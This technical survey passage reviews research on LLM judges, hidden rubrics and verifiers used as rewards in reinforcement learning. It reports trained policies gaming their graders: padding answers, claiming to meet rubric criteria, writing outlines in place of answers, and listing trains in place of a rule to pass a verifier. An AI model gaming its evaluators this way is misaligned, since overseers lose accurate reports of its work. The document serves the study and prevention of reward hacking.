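When the reference and the judge's own answer disagree, which one to trust depends on how often each is wrong. Suppose 2% of references are wrong, the judge's own answers are wrong on 20% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones, and these errors are independent. On hard questions, only the reference is right in 19.6% of cases (0.98 × 0.20) and only the judge is right in 1.6% (0.02 × 0.80), so the reference is right in 92% of the disagreements where one of them is right. On easy questions, the figures are 0.98% and 1.98%, so the judge is right in two-thirds of such disagreements. A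 judge should therefore defer to the reference on hard questions, which is also where training is most vulnerable to false acceptances.

Training adds a further risk, because the policy can learn to persuade the judge to overrule its reference. The responses in Lee and colleagues' test were single sentences with no attempt at persuasion, but a policy in training can add a confident explanation of why its answer is right, and reward will reinforce whatever explanations work. The policy can also learn the judge's misconceptions, as it can when a judge grades against its own solution. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 35% of the answers that contradicted a random reference. Those answers were true, but a judge may also favour a false belief over a correct reference.

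Separating the two decisions would be safer. The judge could mark strictly against the reference and report any doubts about it, and the developers could remove doubtful questions from training until a person has checked them. The gaps in the literacy benchmark were found in a similar way, when many models consistently gave the same unlisted answer. Such agreement is a reason to check a reference but doesn't prove it wrong, since models often share mistakes.

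The conflict is harder to see in essays and advice. A reference may be right on four points and wrong on a fifth, and a judge can discount the fifth without its verdict showing this. Lee and colleagues didn't test such cases.

### What references cost and who writes them

Model-written references are cheap. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3. Even references from a weak model can help a weak judge. Those from Tulu-2-7B, a small older model, raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.0% to 73.1%, but raised Llama-3.1-70B's only from 83.2% to 83.4%. As judges improve, useful references have to come from stronger models or from people.

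Lyu, Wang and colleagues compared human-written references with ones from GPT-4 Turbo, and every judge agreed with people more often when given the human-written ones. But the same judges preferred model-written text to human-written text in direct comparisons, so a human reference is more useful as context for comparing two responses than as a response to compare the policy's output against.

Shi and colleagues looked for a similar benefit on LLMBar-Adversarial. They picked 23 pairs that GPT-4o had misjudged, and an expert revised GPT-4o's references for them without seeing the responses being judged. GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five of the 319 pairs, but its score on those 23 could hardly have fallen. The gains of about two points for GPT-4.1, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are better evidence, because the pairs weren't chosen based on those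 judges' errors.

Existing writing can serve as reference answers. Rajendhran and colleagues bought 100 short-story anthologies and worked backwards from each of 1,388 stories to a prompt that might have produced it. Training and judging then cost just under $500 per model. Copyright prevents them from releasing the stories, so other researchers can't repeat the training with the same references.

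## Hidden rubrics in medicine and science

With a hidden rubric, the judge answers yes or no on each of a list of criteria. These answers show which points the judge counted, unlike a single verdict from comparing a long response with a whole reference answer. An expert or a strong model writes the criteria, often working from a reference answer. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge also sees a passage from the scientific document that the question is based on.

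### From criteria to a reward

For each criterion, the judge records g = 1 if it describes the response and g = 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with a positive weight w describe things a response should do, and criteria with a negative weight describe faults. The reward is

R = [Σ₊ w × g + Σ₋ |w| × (1 − g)] ÷ Σ |w|

where Σ₊ adds up the positive criteria, Σ₋ adds up the negative ones and Σ covers both. A response therefore earns points for each good thing it does and each fault it avoids.

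HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one conversation, the user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The table applies three of the rubric's criteria to a hypothetical response that explains only some stretches and how to hold the phone.

| Criterion | Weight | True of the response? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to relieve the strain and improve posture | +9 | Yes | 9 of 9 |
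| Suggests texting less and calling more | +6 | No | 0 of 6 |
| Fails to advise seeing a professional if symptoms such as numbness develop | −5 | Yes | 0 of 5 |

The reward is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. One sentence about numbness would raise it to 0.70, and another about phone calls would raise it to 1. Adding three pages about the anatomy of the neck would not lower the reward under any of these three criteria.

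Some researchers subtract the weights of any faults and divide by the positive weights alone. Here that gives (9 − 5) ÷ 15, or 0.27. GRPO computes the same advantages either way, because the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and scale for any one question.

### Training with a weaker and a stronger judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of criteria that models wrote from reference responses. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini judged one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run, judged the other. As an audit, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked responses against the same rubrics.

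Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. Mahmoud and colleagues picked out the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check, and defined

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly accepted criteria.

A rate of 65% means that every panel member judged that about two-thirds, by weight, of what the policy seemed to have just learned was missing from its responses.

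| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medicine | Agreement with panel, science | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement figures come from responses the policy wrote before training. The problem also occurred in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

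Once a policy runs out of real improvements, chance changes in the judge's verdicts make up more of the new credits, and this alone can raise the exploitation rate. But other measures also show that training against GPT-4o-mini stopped helping. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end. On HealthBench, the policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 at step 200 and then fell to 0.28. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.32 and stayed there. Each setting had only one run.

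The two judges look much closer on a static test. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with experts' pass-or-fail marks on fixed responses, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. The panel members scored 79 to 81, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the errors the panel attributed to GPT-OSS-120B may be the panel's own.

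### How judges credit what is missing

By the panel's standard, the training judges wrongly accepted 53,447 criteria across the four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each error and a smaller model sort the explanations into three types. The table illustrates each type with an invented response, using the same medical criterion throughout. That criterion requires a response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

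| The judge's error | Share of errors | Response the judge might wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36% | "Plasma volume increases more than red cell mass." (no mention of dilution) |
| Reads in something the response left unstated | 35% | "Haemoglobin readings often fall in pregnancy." |
| Accepts a different claim on the same topic | 29% | "The heart pumps more blood in pregnancy." |

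GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The judges' prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 responses, deleting everything that a particular criterion required and leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still accepted 82% of the criteria it had accepted before, and GPT-5.4-mini still accepted 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two judges still accepted 93% and 95%. Removing the required content therefore made only a modest difference, although some of it may have survived the edits.

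### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still favour the worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. The three panel judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

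| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges had instructions to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate response above a long list with several errors, which would favour the original model. But the responses had also changed in ways that don't depend on these instructions. Their average length grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and they contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind.

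Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 9%. Listing the facts that belong in an answer about anaemia is fairly easy, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might add. Adding a sentence can therefore earn points and rarely loses any. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other criteria that it met fell from 52% to 50%.

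This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with more penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, credit for a reminder to drink water can offset a missed emergency. A policy trained on such a sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

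The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and varied how the criteria were turned into a reward, while keeping their wording the same. "Coverage" in the table is the HealthBench score under each question's own rubric. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training.

| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
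|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with the length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that pay only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so missing criteria can't fully explain the loss. A judge that read the whole list and gave one score also did better than the weighted sum on both measures, which counts against splitting a judgement into many separate checks. But every trained policy was still far less appropriate than the original model. The decline also depends on the subject, since in creative writing two judges that weren't given a rubric almost always preferred the trained policy.

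Better marking and better rubrics address different errors, though the two interact. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points with the weaker judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

### Claiming to meet the criteria

A policy can also earn credit by stating that its response is good. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *OPD Before RL*, which compared two ways to prepare a policy for reinforcement learning on science questions. In both, a larger model could see the rubric. One policy learned to imitate complete answers that the larger model wrote to score as high as possible. The other wrote its own responses and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next word. Both policies then trained against the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

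After 600 steps, a keyword search found claims of correctness or of meeting the rubric in 75.2% of responses from the policy that had imitated answers, compared with 1.7% of responses from the other policy. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The imitating policy's response described a derivation and included statements that it was "at least 7000 words long" and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks and gave 0.65 to the other policy's response, which contained actual formulas.

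Wang and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B mark the flagged responses again. In a new prompt, they told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it accepted. A program then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The table shows the effect on the average score of the first policy's 4,096 responses, 3,082 of which had been flagged.

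| Marking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| New prompt, with quotations | 0.422 |
| New prompt, with the program's checks | 0.404 |

The second policy's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, so the new procedure wasn't simply harsher on everything. Most of the drop for the first policy came before the program checked any quotations. The instruction to ignore claims and the request for quotations were in the same prompt, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The original prompt had also asked for verdicts without explanations.

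When the larger model's prompt no longer included the instruction to maximise the score, the policy that imitated that model's answers began to use a different hack, writing outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and the judge awarded it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, 43% of its responses contained at least five such instructions. Marking with evidence lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

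Wang and colleagues used quotations only to re-mark finished responses, so these results don't show what a policy would learn if its reward came from a judge that quotes the response. A quotation proves that the response contains a sentence, but not that the sentence is true, and a policy could still pad its responses with quotable sentences. A judge also can't demonstrate qualities such as conciseness by quoting a single sentence.

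Fan and Yoon built a related check into training. For each criterion, their judge separately scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims. Only the lowest score counts, so a confident claim with no content gets little credit. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, was 6 to 20 points higher than after training with an ordinary judge. The method also revised the rubrics during training and rewarded responses from which a small model could answer factual questions, so the gain can't be attributed to the three scores alone.

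### Rubrics written by models

A rubric can itself reward a false answer, in which case a policy can score well without fooling the judge. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rubrics on 169 questions that the supplied documents can't settle, so an honest response has to say that they can't. One question asks for a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials and give no such figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that the absence of trials meant a probability of zero. A response that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest one scored 36.

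Eleven models wrote rubrics from the questions and documents. Claude Opus then read each rubric and wrote a response designed to score as highly as possible on it, and Claude Haiku graded that response alongside an honest one. Each question also had a private certificate stating which claims the documents allow. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if Opus's response scored at least as high as the honest one and broke the certificate's rules.

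On 150 of the questions, the attack succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. The range was 36% to 98% on 45 hard questions, chosen because at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed on them. Rubrics made directly from the certificates were never exploited on those 45 questions. The setup partly guaranteed this result, because the same certificates were used to determine what counted as a violation, but it suggests that such questions can be marked fairly with a suitable rubric.

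Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. For three models, the rates on the hard questions fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on which model checks for violations. With the same rubrics, responses and scores, the rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked and 76% when GPT-5.6-sol did.

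The test did not involve training a policy, so it shows that the flaws exist but not how often a policy would find them during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a way to look for some flaws before training, by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changes. With the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training.

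### Whether hiding the rubric helps

Hiding the rubric changes what the policy has to learn. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the original model's prompt, its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. A policy that could see the rubric would therefore earn most of the reward by following it, and might learn little about answering questions that come without a rubric.

Researchers can use the same comparison to audit training without a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same words were when the policy saw only the question. The gap narrowed as the policy learned to produce what the rubric asked for without seeing it. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing around when the panel's reward peaked, while the judge's own reward gave no indication that training should stop.

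Hiding the rubric may also make direct attacks harder. In Qin and colleagues' main test, the attacker could read the rubric, and they suggest that it used the specific criteria to work out which false claim to make. In a smaller test on 18 questions, a model that could not see the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each question. On the 13 questions with at least one honest answer, the highest-scoring answer was always honest. However, this model was not told to cheat, and choosing among five answers applies far less pressure than training does.

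During training, a policy can learn what rubrics tend to reward without reading them. A disclaimer that earns points on one medical question will probably earn them on the next. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the policy went from meeting 26% of safety-disclaimer criteria to meeting 60%. It improved less on criteria that required a specific statement, which is much harder to guess, going from 21% to 34%.

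*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B against hidden rubrics that repeated generic criteria such as "well-organized". GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to separate test questions as an audit. In medicine, the score Claude gave peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave the same responses climbed to 72%. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

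One comparison suggests that hiding the rubric from the start gives little protection against this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tested RuscaRL, which shows the policy rubrics early in training and gradually withdraws them. Appropriateness fell about as much as when the policy never saw the rubrics. The two methods differ in other ways, but both add up the criteria, and that seems to have mattered more than whether the rubrics were hidden.

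Yang and colleagues tried to make the rubric less predictable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step. They scored all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. In science, Claude's score fell by 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked better, because no near-copy of a dropped criterion remained to reward the same template. But over many steps, each criterion still contributes reward in proportion to its weight, so the template still increases reward on average. This may be why random dropping slowed the decline without stopping it.

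Criteria that never enter the reward are more useful as a warning that answers are getting worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tracked the physicians' separate criteria during training with the weighted sum as the reward. Appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, while the rubric score rose.

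## Judges that run code, and checks that cover part of a task

A judge that only reads a response can't reliably count words, check arithmetic or tell whether a program works. With an interpreter, it can write a short program that does the check and then read the output. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to do this. TIR-Judge has no reference answer, so its only extra information about the responses is the output of its own code.

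### Writing a test and reading the result

In one of their examples, the user wants a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, that contains the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge compares two letters as follows:

1. It lists the requirements it can check, which are the capitals and the number of Os.
2. It writes a few lines of Python that count the Os and compare each letter with its upper-case version.
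3. The interpreter runs the code and returns the output. The first letter has 58 Os and is all in capitals. The second has 60 Os but isn't all in capitals.
4. The judge reads the output and picks the first letter.

If the output leaves something open, the judge can write another program before it decides.

Qwen3-8B, the model that Xu, Chen and colleagues trained to make TIR-Judge, compared the same letters by reading them. It counted 23 Os in the first and 20 in the second, missed the lower-case words, and picked the second letter because it supposedly had more Os.

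The training set had about 26,000 examples, each with a better response and at least one worse one. People had labelled some of them, and answer keys or simple programs had settled the rest. The judge learned through a variant of GRPO with this reward:

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

C is 1 if the judge prefers the better response and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the judge follows the required format and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict with broken code therefore gets a reward of 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0. On prompts about safety or general conversation, the judge gets full reward only if it doesn't use the interpreter, which teaches it when code is unnecessary.

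One version of the judge began by imitating 10,000 transcripts from a stronger model. Another, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned from its own transcripts instead. After a round of reinforcement learning, Xu, Chen and colleagues kept the successful ones, preferring short transcripts with few tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on these and repeated the process.

### When an interpreter makes a judge worse

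The next table compares three judges with 8 billion parameters. In the first three rows, the judge sees both responses together. In the last two, it scores each response separately and is right if the better one gets the higher score.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with interpreter | TIR-Judge-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (mixed reasoning tasks), pairs | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
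| IFBench (following instructions), pairs | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| CodeJudgeBench (programs), pairs | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| IFBench, scored separately | 55.9% | 27.1% | 66.8% |
| CodeJudgeBench, scored separately | 54.9% | 45.9% | 60.8% |

The interpreter raised the untrained judge's accuracy on mathematics pairs from 80% to 85%, but made it worse at checking instructions and programs. The 27.1% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the judge often gave both responses the same score. Only about 5% of the untrained judge's code had syntax errors, which can hardly explain the whole drop. The judge must also have tested the wrong things or drawn the wrong conclusions from the output.

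Stronger models can have the same problem. With a code interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness but fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench, a more general test.

Part of TIR-Judge's improvement could have come from the extra training rather than the interpreter. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the interpreter was better on reasoning and on following instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on conversation and safety, which require little computation.

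Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges web search and code execution and tested them on long factual answers, mathematics and code. The tools improved accuracy in many cases but not all, and small changes, such as to the wording of the prompt, had a large effect. Gains were also uneven when You and colleagues used three benchmarks to compare five judges that gather their own evidence.

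All these results measure static accuracy. Xu, Chen and colleagues also used TIR-Judge to pick the best of several responses from other models, and it beat a text-only judge by 3.9 to 6.7 points on hard programming and mathematics problems. Picking this way favors some responses with errors that fool the judge, but it doesn't train the model that wrote them to make more of those errors. The researchers leave training a policy with TIR-Judge to future work.

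### Units and rounding

A judge that already has a reference answer can use an interpreter to compare it with the response. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) built a 4-billion-parameter judge for scientific questions, where two correct answers may be different formulas for the same number. The judge has a Python interpreter and a tool that converts units. If the reference is 1.5 kJ and the response is 1,500 J, the judge can convert one and compare the numbers. It still has to decide how close the numbers must be. Code can show that 9.8 and 9.81 differ by 0.01, but whether that difference matters depends on the question.

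Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on 29,339 examples of successful tool use. Without this step, it often got stuck calling tools repeatedly. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right verdict, plus 0.5 if the judge had used a tool, and a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong verdict without a tool. This reward encourages tool use, whereas TIR-Judge's sometimes discourages it. However, Feng and colleagues had chosen questions that often need calculation. When the judge used a tool, its verdict was right 77% of the time before reinforcement learning and 90% afterward.

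On VerifyBench-Hard, a set of answers that are hard to mark, the judge was 91.9% accurate. OpenAI's much larger o3 scored 88.7% without tools, and the model Feng and colleagues started from scored 84.1%.

Feng and colleagues also used this judge to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 42,000 competition problems, then tested the trained policy on the AIME exams from 2024 and 2025. It scored 1.7 to 6.6 points higher on the 2024 exam, and 1.8 to 6.0 points higher on the 2025 exam, than policies trained with rule-based matching or other judges. The smallest gains amount to less than one problem in 30. The exam scores show that the policy really improved, but they don't show how many wrong answers the judge accepted during training.

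### Inspecting what an agent has changed

An agent's report that it has finished a task is weak evidence that the task is done. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks that involved web research, files, databases and office documents. For the tasks with files, databases and documents, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the state it had left. One judge could read only the record of the actions, while another, based on the same model, could also open the files, query the database or look at the screen.

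The table gives F1 scores without and with these tools. F1 combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45 → 76 | 58 → 83 |
| Spreadsheets | 64 → 82 | 70 → 80 |
| Files | 60 → 68 | 60 → 73 |
| Databases | 66 → 67 | 66 → 73 |
| Multi-step web research | 68 → 76 | 63 → 82 |
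| Average over all seven types | 59 → 72 | 64 → 77 |

Both judges improved by about 13 points on average. If half the attempts are successful, a judge that accepts everything scores 67, and GPT-5 mini did no better than that on databases, even with tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 from the record alone, which was higher than GPT-5 mini's score with tools. Letting the judge take more steps helped, but more reasoning didn't reliably do so. GPT-5 mini averaged 72 at low reasoning effort, 76 at medium and 74 at high.

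*AJ-Bench* measures static accuracy too, and F1 doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. A policy in training would exploit the false acceptances.

### A correct check that misses the point

Running code can reliably show whether it passes a check, but the check may not measure whether the code does the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only the visible tests, or that treats printed output as proof of success, can reward code that doesn't do the task. It proposes searching the checker for such flaws before training starts. A policy can also pass by tampering with the tests, but if the tests cover only part of the task, it can pass without tampering and without doing the rest.

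*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with puzzles about trains. In a simple version, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A program applies the model's answer to the listed trains and checks whether it gives the right directions.

An answer that states only "train0 goes east" also passes. The program makes no mistake, since the answer gives the right direction for every listed train, but the answer contains no rule and would be useless for a new train. GPT-5 sometimes disguised such a list as a rule by stating that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

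Helff and colleagues detect these answers by renaming the trains and cars and running each answer again. The colours and other properties stay the same, so the puzzle is logically equivalent. The rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and over 80 at high effort, mostly on the harder puzzles. GPT-5 gave only four, while the small GPT-5 nano gave 368. Helff and colleagues found none from models that, as far as is known, had no reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Two models that had such training also gave none, so this training doesn't always cause the problem.

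Helff and colleagues tested the cause directly by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. One copy earned reward from the original check and the other from the check on renamed puzzles. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero.

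The new names work as private information. The policy can't list names it hasn't seen, so a general rule becomes the easiest way to earn reward. The policy could still take a shortcut by listing each eastbound train's full combination of colours and other properties, because that list would still work after renaming. The check also requires a task like this one, where developers know which changes leave the right answer intact.

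### Weakening an exact checker in seven ways

A checker's error is usually hard to measure because nobody can compute the true score for every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute it. The model must explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target, and there are 124,416 possible cases.

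Because the program can go through all the cases, it can find every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Suppose the rules block an action because of three particular features. A good explanation cites those three and nothing else. The exact reward combines two measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the cited features that matter.
- **Recall** is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites.

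The reward is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the three features and five irrelevant ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 3/8, so its reward is 0.55 before any penalties.

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven worse checkers, each with one flaw:

- **Outcome only** checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
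- **Sufficiency** checks whether the cited features are enough to guarantee the decision.
- **Recall only** leaves out precision.
- **Noise** randomly changes which features the checker thinks the explanation cited.
- **Grouped features** treats related features as the same.
- **Missing rule** uses an outdated copy of the access rules.
- **Language model** has Claude Haiku identify the cited features, in place of a fixed program.

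They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each checker for 150 steps and used the exact reward as a held-out check. The policy's true score was 0.73 before training. The table gives its true score on 96 unseen cases after training and the score the checker gave at the end of training. Where two figures appear, they come from two runs.

| Checker | True score | Checker's own score |
|---|---|---|
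| Exact | 0.84, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.89 |
| Missing rule | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.62, 0.46 |
| Language model | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Grouped features | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.96, 0.98 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.35 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Outcome only | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Recall only | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67, 0.64 | 1.00, 0.99 |

The policy exploited two of the checkers, sufficiency and recall-only, by padding its answers with extra features. With both, the average number of cited features rose from between five and six to between seven and nine, while training with the exact reward lowered it to about four. Neither checker lowers the score for an irrelevant feature, so the policy can safely earn full marks by citing almost every feature. A rubric that consists mostly of required facts has the same weakness, which may be why the medical answers in Mahmoud and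 colleagues' experiment grew so long.

The outcome-only checker failed for a different reason. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all the responses in a group often got the same mark, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave the policy no learning signal.

Noise hurt results more than its rate suggests because it applies to each feature separately. At 15% noise, the chance of reading all ten features correctly is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so the checker misread at least one feature in about 80% of responses.

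### Why the order matters more than the marks

The checker with a missing rule gave marks that were 0.3 to 0.4 too low at the end of training, yet the policy learned about as much as with the exact reward. This is because GRPO compares each reward only with the others in its group. The next table shows a hypothetical group of three explanations for a decision that depends on three features, with the advantages in brackets.

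| Features cited | Exact reward | Every mark 0.3 too low | Recall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.50 (0.08) | 0.67 (−1.15) |
| All three | 1.00 (0.96) | 0.70 (0.96) | 1.00 (0.58) |
| All three and five others | 0.55 (−1.04) | 0.25 (−1.04) | 1.00 (0.58) |

Lowering every mark by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged. Scoring on recall alone gives the padded explanation the same advantage as the best one, so training makes padded explanations more common. The real checker with a missing rule lowered some marks more than others, but it rarely changed their order.

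Arunkumar and colleagues measured this before training using *selection error*, how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations. Guessing gives 0.5. Selection error was 0.50 for outcome only, 0.21 for sufficiency and 0.13 for recall only, but 0.05 or less for the missing rule and grouped features. The measurement is static, but unlike ordinary accuracy, it uses explanations written to include padding and other likely faults.

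Checkers whose marks were too high on average (*optimistic* checkers) did about 2.3 times as much damage as those whose marks were too low (*pessimistic* checkers), for the same amount of wrong ordering that reached the policy. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest that an optimistic checker rewards bad habits that the policy can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good work.

When they repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings, training on sufficiency did worse than training on the exact reward in all ten runs, clearly so in seven. The loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and they couldn't explain why it was smaller. Optimistic checkers again did more damage, but the ratio of the damage could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

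The good result with a language model comes from one run. Claude Haiku only had to identify which features the explanation cited, and the program did the rest. A judge that must also decide which features matter can make many more kinds of mistakes.

Even the exact reward can hide a problem when the task changes. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the policies on 80 cases from real sets of access rules that were not used in training. The policy trained on sufficiency still cited nearly everything, but it got the highest combined score, 0.78, because its recall of 0.97 outweighed its low precision.

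### Learning only from failures

Many incomplete checks are reliable in one direction. If a program fails a valid test, it is wrong, but if it passes, it may still fail on untested inputs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured this for responses from Qwen3-4B in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*.

| Check | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accepted responses that were wrong | Wrong responses that the check caught |
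|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, TACO (programs) | 100% | 65% | 88% |
| Public tests, CodeContests (programs) | 100% | 21% | 91% |
| Constraint checks, ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| Model looks for errors, OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 96% | 46% | 13% |

If the tests themselves are right, the 100% figures follow from the definition, since every correct response has to pass these checks. A language model that looks for errors isn't guaranteed to accept every correct response, but it rarely rejected one here.

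Suppose the policy writes 16 programs for a TACO problem, and four pass. GRPO gives each of the four an advantage of about 1.7, although on average two or three of them are wrong. Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, gives the passing programs no direct reward and makes the failing ones less likely. For a failing response, the strength of the push is proportional to

(number that passed ÷ group size) × 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−βΔ))

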